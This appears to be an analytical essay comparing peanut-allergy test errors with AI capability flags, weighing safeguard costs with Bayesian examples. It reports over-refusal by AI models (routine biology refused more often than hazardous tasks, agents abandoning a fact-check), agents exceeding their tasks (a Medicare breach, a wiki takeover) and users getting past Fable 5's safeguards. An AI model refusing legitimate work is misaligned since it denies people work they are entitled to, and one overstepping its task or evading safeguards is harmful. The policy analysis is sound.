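A capability flag is a poor guide to this kind of incident. Hacking tests measure whether a model can break into a system when told to. The Medicare agent needed that ability, but it also had to go beyond its task, and measuring how often that happens requires a different test. Agents can also misbehave without a malicious user, so Righetti's estimate that only a tiny share of people would attempt a biological attack is no reason to expect agent misconduct to be rare.

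### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Of the misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026, only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Those models may be less useful to attackers than their test scores imply, but the low number could also be because Mythos 5 isn't open to the public, Fable has strong safeguards, or some misuse went unnoticed. The bird flu case is direct evidence that safeguards made a difference. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the filters on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work.

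Avoidance creates the same problem for allergists. At about 12 accidental exposures per 100 children a year, a truly allergic child has a 54% chance of going five years without one. The chance is probably higher, because accidents seem to cluster in some patients. In the Danish survey, 22% of those who had reacted by accident reported at least 21 reactions. So parents who have kept peanut out of the house and seen no reaction for five years have learned very little about whether the original test was right.

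A similar calculation is possible for a flagged model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model without safeguards would cause an average of one serious incident a year. After a year without an incident, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 27%. If the developer adds safeguards that prevent nine out of ten incidents, a year without an incident is 90% likely even if the model is dangerous, so the chance falls only to about 48%. Better safeguards therefore make the absence of harm weaker evidence that a model is safe.

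Comparing flags with recorded misuse can even make flagged models look safer than unflagged ones. Attackers use the models they can get, so lightly restricted models may have long records of misuse while heavily restricted ones have almost none. The tree-nut registry shows the same pattern, since most of the anaphylaxis occurred in children who had no diagnosis.

Cases where the protection failed are more informative. Accidental exposures show allergists what happens when a child who normally avoids peanut eats some. Vasse, Moyart and colleagues (2025), in *Children Allergic to Peanut and/or Tree Nuts Are at Risk*, treat such accidents as evidence that avoidance alone is not enough. The nearest AI equivalent is a request that gets past a safeguard or goes to a model without one. The chikungunya platform could have been an example, but, as Gounder points out, Anthropic did not say whether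 the other company's model answered the requests that Claude refused.

Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons include a clearer example, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Claude gave real engineering help, but there is no evidence that the group got a working weapon from it.

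### Missing cases

Both records are incomplete. Turner set up a voluntary British registry for accidental allergic reactions, which received 296 valid reports in just under two years, probably fewer than 5% of the reactions that occurred. Only 11 of the country's roughly 170 emergency departments signed up, mainly because staff had no time to fill in the forms. Deaths are much less likely to go unreported, so such a registry may make allergic reactions look deadlier than they are. If 95% of non-fatal reactions go unreported but every death is counted, the apparent death rate is about 20 times the true rate.

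AI companies have less innocent reasons for not reporting incidents. Fortune (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The public learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays in Canberra too.

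A company can also report only the misuse it can see. The chikungunya platform used a service that did not keep copies of conversations, so Anthropic could not see their content. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer has no record. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence of possible biological misuse of its own models. The lack of similar reports from other companies is therefore weak evidence about how people use their models.

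### Did AI make the difference?

Even when an attack is well documented, it may be unclear how much AI contributed. Allergists have a simpler version of this problem. In 41 of the 296 British reports, the reaction had no obvious trigger, and most of those patients had hives or swelling, which an infection can cause. A double-blind food challenge can settle such doubts, but nobody can rerun a cyberattack without AI for comparison.

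Anthropic's records are good evidence that AI did much of the work. In one theft, suspected ShinyHunters members took login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of it. But ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. Anthropic's evidence also fits earlier reports that link the Russian-speaking spies to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group. Both groups could probably have attacked many of the same targets without AI, though perhaps more slowly.

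The activist is a stronger candidate for real uplift. Anthropic argues that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement, and it depends on how skilled the activist already was. One of the two Chinese undergraduates, for example, had interned at a security company.

Google was more cautious in February 2026. It reported that state-backed hackers were using language models for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages, but that it had not yet seen them gain breakthrough capabilities. Google was describing late 2025, whereas Anthropic's cases run to August 2026, so both companies may be right about the periods they studied. Following the same attackers over time would give better evidence. If a group used to take a week to get from its first stolen password to a full copy of a victim's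 data, and took three hours after adopting AI, the change would be hard to explain without the model.

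## Acting on a positive result: the cost of each kind of error

After a positive result, parents or a developer have to decide what to do, and the probability of harm is only part of that decision. A simple rule also takes into account how bad the harm would be and what it costs to prevent it:

act if (probability of harm × size of harm) > cost of acting

If the harm would be ten times as bad as the burden of preventing it, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 10%. If it would be a thousand times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. When the action would prevent only part of the harm, only that part counts in this comparison.

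### A child with a 16% chance of peanut allergy

For the one-year-old nobody suspected of an allergy, a positive skin test raised the chance of peanut allergy from 3% to about 16%. Using invented scores, suppose the parents rate the harm to an allergic child from eating a serving of peanut at home at 100, and the harm of keeping peanut out of the child's diet for years at 10. Feeding the child peanut at home then has an average harm of 16% × 100, or 16. That is more than the 10 for avoidance, so on these scores the parents should avoid peanut, even though 84 of every 100 such children could eat it.

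They could also ask for a food challenge. If the hospital visit scores 2 and a reaction under supervision scores 20, the average cost is

2 + (16% × 20) + (16% × 10) = 6.8

where the last term is the cost of avoidance for the children who turn out to be allergic. The challenge is therefore better than either guess. With these scores, it is the best choice for any child whose chance of allergy is between about 3% and 27%. Below that range the parents may as well feed the child peanut, and above it they may as well avoid it.

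The score of 10 for avoidance is probably the easiest one to get wrong, because avoiding a food looks like the safe option.

### What avoidance costs

In *Prevalence of Avoidant/Restrictive Food Intake Disorder (ARFID) in children*, Ciciulla, Koplin and colleagues (2026) list poor nutrition, slower growth and parental anxiety among the possible effects of an exclusion diet without proper support. They also looked for signs of ARFID in 951 ten-year-olds from the HealthNuts study. Children with this eating disorder eat too little or too narrow a diet for reasons unrelated to body image, such as fear of choking.

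On a screening questionnaire, 23% of the children with a current food allergy had possible ARFID, compared with 21% of those without one. That is no real difference, although with only 102 allergic children the study could have missed a moderate one. The questionnaire did not ask about fear of allergic reactions. Counting that fear as a symptom raised the figure for allergic children to 32%, but the researchers had no comparable figure for the other children.

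The questionnaire probably produces false positives too, since a pooled estimate from other studies puts the prevalence of ARFID at about 4.5%. The study also compared children with and without an allergy, so it cannot show what happens to a child who avoids peanut for years because of a misleading skin test.

The best evidence that avoidance does harm comes from the LEAP trial, published in 2015 as *Randomized trial of peanut consumption in infants at risk for peanut allergy*. It enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. Half ate peanut at least three times a week until age five, and the other half avoided it. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* gives the number of infants who had to eat peanut to prevent one case of peanut allergy.

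| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanut | Allergic at five after eating peanut | Infants per allergy prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wheal (530 infants) | 13.7% | 1.9% | 8.5 |
| Wheal of 1–4 mm (98 infants) | 35.3% | 10.6% | 4 |

So avoidance more than tripled the rate of allergy among infants with a small positive test, the infants whose parents would have felt most justified in avoiding peanut. The percentages in that row correspond to about 18 of 51 children who avoided peanut and 5 of 47 who ate it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The trial excluded 76 infants with larger wheals because they seemed too likely to react, so its results don't apply to them.

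Doctors had been giving the opposite advice. Allergic Living reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended in 2000 that children at risk avoid peanut, then withdrew the advice in 2008 as allergy rates kept rising. One clue was that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among children in Israel, where babies ate peanut early, according to *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention*.

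LEAP changes the worked example. The unsuspected one-year-old has a lower risk than the LEAP infants, so suppose avoidance raises that child's chance of a lasting allergy by 10 percentage points rather than 25. Even if the parents think a lasting allergy is no worse than one reaction at home, this raises the expected harm of avoidance from 10 to 20. Feeding the child peanut at home, at 16, now looks better than avoidance, and the challenge is still better than both.

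### When the all-clear changes nothing

Passing a food challenge ends a child's needless avoidance only if the family then serves the food. In *Failure of introduction of food allergens after negative oral food challenge tests*, families at a Rotterdam hospital answered questions about 186 challenges their children had passed. After 28% of them, the child still did not eat the food. The figure was 40% for peanut and hazelnut. The most common reasons were a reaction at home and dislike of the food, followed by fear and habit. In 4% of cases, the parents were convinced the child had failed the challenge.

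Some of this caution was reasonable. The challenge doses were small, so a larger serving at home could have caused a real reaction.

The same hospital later gave families a written plan, a food diary and follow-up phone calls. *Improving Successful Introduction after a Negative Food Challenge Test* (Emons, van Gunst and colleagues, 2020) reports that full introduction of the food rose from 56% to 82%. The study was not randomised, and the newer patients were younger and ate more peanut during the challenge, but the improvement is large enough that the extra help probably mattered.

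Emons and colleagues add that some children who passed a peanut challenge and then rarely ate peanut became allergic again. But a year's break may be safe for children who have eaten peanut regularly since infancy. *Effect of Avoidance on Peanut Allergy after Early Peanut Consumption* (Du Toit, Sayre and colleagues, 2016) found no significant rise in allergy when the LEAP children who had been eating peanut stopped for 12 months.

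AI developers do relax safeguards, but none seems to have publicly withdrawn a capability flag because a model turned out to be harmless. The best candidate was Claude Opus 4, which was the first model under ASL-3 protections and was included in the Active Site trial. But the trial's null result was too uncertain to clear the model, and it came out nine months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had more capable models, so clearing Opus 4 would have achieved little. Because a cleared model may be obsolete within a year, clearing it brings a shorter benefit than clearing a child of peanut allergy, who can then eat peanut for decades.

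### The rule for a flagged model

The figures in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a flagged model has a 16% chance of being able to help people start an epidemic. Suppose also that a model with that ability and no safeguards would cause 12,000 extra deaths a year on average, roughly the gap between Righetti's two central estimates. If safeguards prevent 90% of those deaths, they save

16% × 12,000 × 90% = about 1,700 lives a year

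The developer should then add the safeguards unless they would do more harm than that, for example by slowing medical research. If 12,000 is ten times too high, the benefit is about 170 lives, and if it is ten times too low, about 17,000. Righetti's range is wide enough to make either error possible. Nobody seems to have estimated the safeguards' harm in lives, so the developer can't yet use the rule to decide. But the rule does show that the flag probably being wrong is not enough reason to reject safeguards, since they could still be worth adding in this example, where the flag is wrong 84% of the time.

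### What safeguards cost biologists

Most of the harms recorded so far are refusals. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, the data scientist Stephen Turner (2026) describes using a group of Claude agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity research. The review discussed topics such as ways to evade safety screening, and nearly every model he tried eventually refused to continue, so he checked it by hand. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher in Nigeria describes safeguards restricting work on a Lassa fever vaccine that the government had asked scientists to develop.

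LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measured how common this is. Specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. For those combinations, the likelihood ratio of a refusal was below 1, so on these tasks a refusal made it slightly more likely that the request was legitimate.

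LatchBio attributes this to wording. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the specialists had written the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning terms. Many real attackers may be less careful, so the filters probably do better in practice than in this test. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model processed the task. With GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

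Anthropic deliberately accepted a high rate of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch and passed them to a weaker model because it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the filter, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unusable for professional biology. Anthropic cites the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed from a toxic component of snake venom, as an example of what such limits could hold up.

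The blocked biologists lose the model's help whether or not the flag is correct, but blocking them provides some protection only if the model really could help someone build a weapon.

### Restricted releases and the June 2026 order

A government can also delay or limit a release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's framework for reviewing new models is voluntary in name only.

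The most drastic case came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

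The grounds for the directive probably did not include a new finding about the models' capabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, and that the company understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including the small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

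On this account, the government issued the order in response to a leak in the safeguards that exposed nothing special. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government may have had information it did not share. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also criticised the decision for not resting on formal testing or any agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

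*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed the controls on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work. The case is therefore good evidence of how disruptive a sudden response can be, but it is weak evidence about false capability flags. Anthropic itself supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

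### The cost of a miss

When an allergy test misses a case, one child may have a frightening reaction. The child will almost certainly survive it, and the reaction reveals the mistake. If a developer misses a dangerous capability, an attack may reveal it, and the average epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people. SecureBio calls this difference between the two kinds of error a "catastrophic asymmetry" and concludes that people will have to act on less certainty than they would demand before approving a drug.

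That is a strong case for precaution, particularly when a measure is easy to reverse. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter within two months, but an epidemic can't be reversed. People can also misuse a public model while researchers collect better evidence. Even Ho and Berg at Epoch AI, who thought the tests behind ASL-3 were weak, considered Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3.

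But if a missed capability is judged far worse than an unnecessary safeguard, the test result can stop mattering. Suppose it is a thousand times as bad, so that a 0.1% chance of danger is enough to justify a safeguard. If a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous and then passes a test as accurate as the peanut skin test, the chance falls only to about 0.6%. The developer should therefore add the safeguard whether the model passes or fails. With those numbers, one could argue for restricting every capable model. Precaution can also do harm that takes years to notice, as the old advice on peanut did. If a safeguard blocks a researcher's question and delays a drug by a year, nobody can identify the patients harmed by the delay.

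Other researchers want confirmation before anyone takes costly measures. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found that research on the subject was immature and often speculative, and called for more rigorous tests of how AI could increase the risk. Similarly, a good allergist will not put a child on a lifelong diet because of a wheal alone. Safeguards against the wrong threat could also use up money and goodwill that a developer will need later to
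address the actual threat.

The weakness of this position is that confirming a positive result can take a long time. Parents can keep peanut away from a child for a few weeks before a food challenge with little difficulty. During a year-long trial of a model, however, a developer must either restrict the model, which is already a precaution, or expose the public to the risk the trial is meant to measure.

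### Matching the safeguard to the evidence

A developer can restrict a model partially. Each safeguard has its own drawbacks and prevents a different share of the harm, so each needs a different amount of evidence to justify it. In this invented example, a dangerous model without safeguards would cause 1,000 units of harm, and each measure is added to those listed above it.

| Safeguard | Cost | Extra share of harm prevented | Worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds |
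|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use and ban abusers | 2 | 30% | 0.7% |
| Block requests about known weapons | 10 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Block nearly all biology | 60 | 15% | 40% |

At a 16% chance of danger, the developer should monitor use and block weapons requests but allow other biology requests. If the harm is scored at 10,000 instead, every threshold falls to a tenth, and blocking nearly all biology requests becomes worthwhile too. People who agree about the evidence may therefore choose different safeguards because they score the harm differently.

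Some developers and testers are moving in this direction. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts biology questions into three risk levels and scores models on whether they refuse the dangerous ones and answer the rest. Anthropic varies its safeguards by user. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access programmes that let vetted organisations use the company's most capable model and let life scientists apply for abilities the company withholds from the public.

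Vetting users reduces the burden on legitimate biologists, but it gives the most help to the people with the most skill. In Righetti's model, biology PhDs account for three-quarters of the risk before AI adds anything. A credential is also weak evidence of intent. The New York Times reports that Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its five biology cases partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

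An allergist can settle doubt about a positive test with a supervised challenge, but nobody can safely stage a catastrophe to check a flagged evaluation. A partial test, such as an uplift trial, is worth running only if its result could change the decision.

Suppose a trial has a 73% chance of detecting a dangerous model, matching the Active Site trial's chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one. If the chance of danger was 16% before the trial, a positive result would raise it to about 74%, enough to justify blocking nearly all biology under the original scores. A null result would lower it to about 5%, still above the 2.5% needed to justify the weapons filter. The developer would therefore keep that filter whatever the trial found, and would be paying for the trial only to learn whether to block more.
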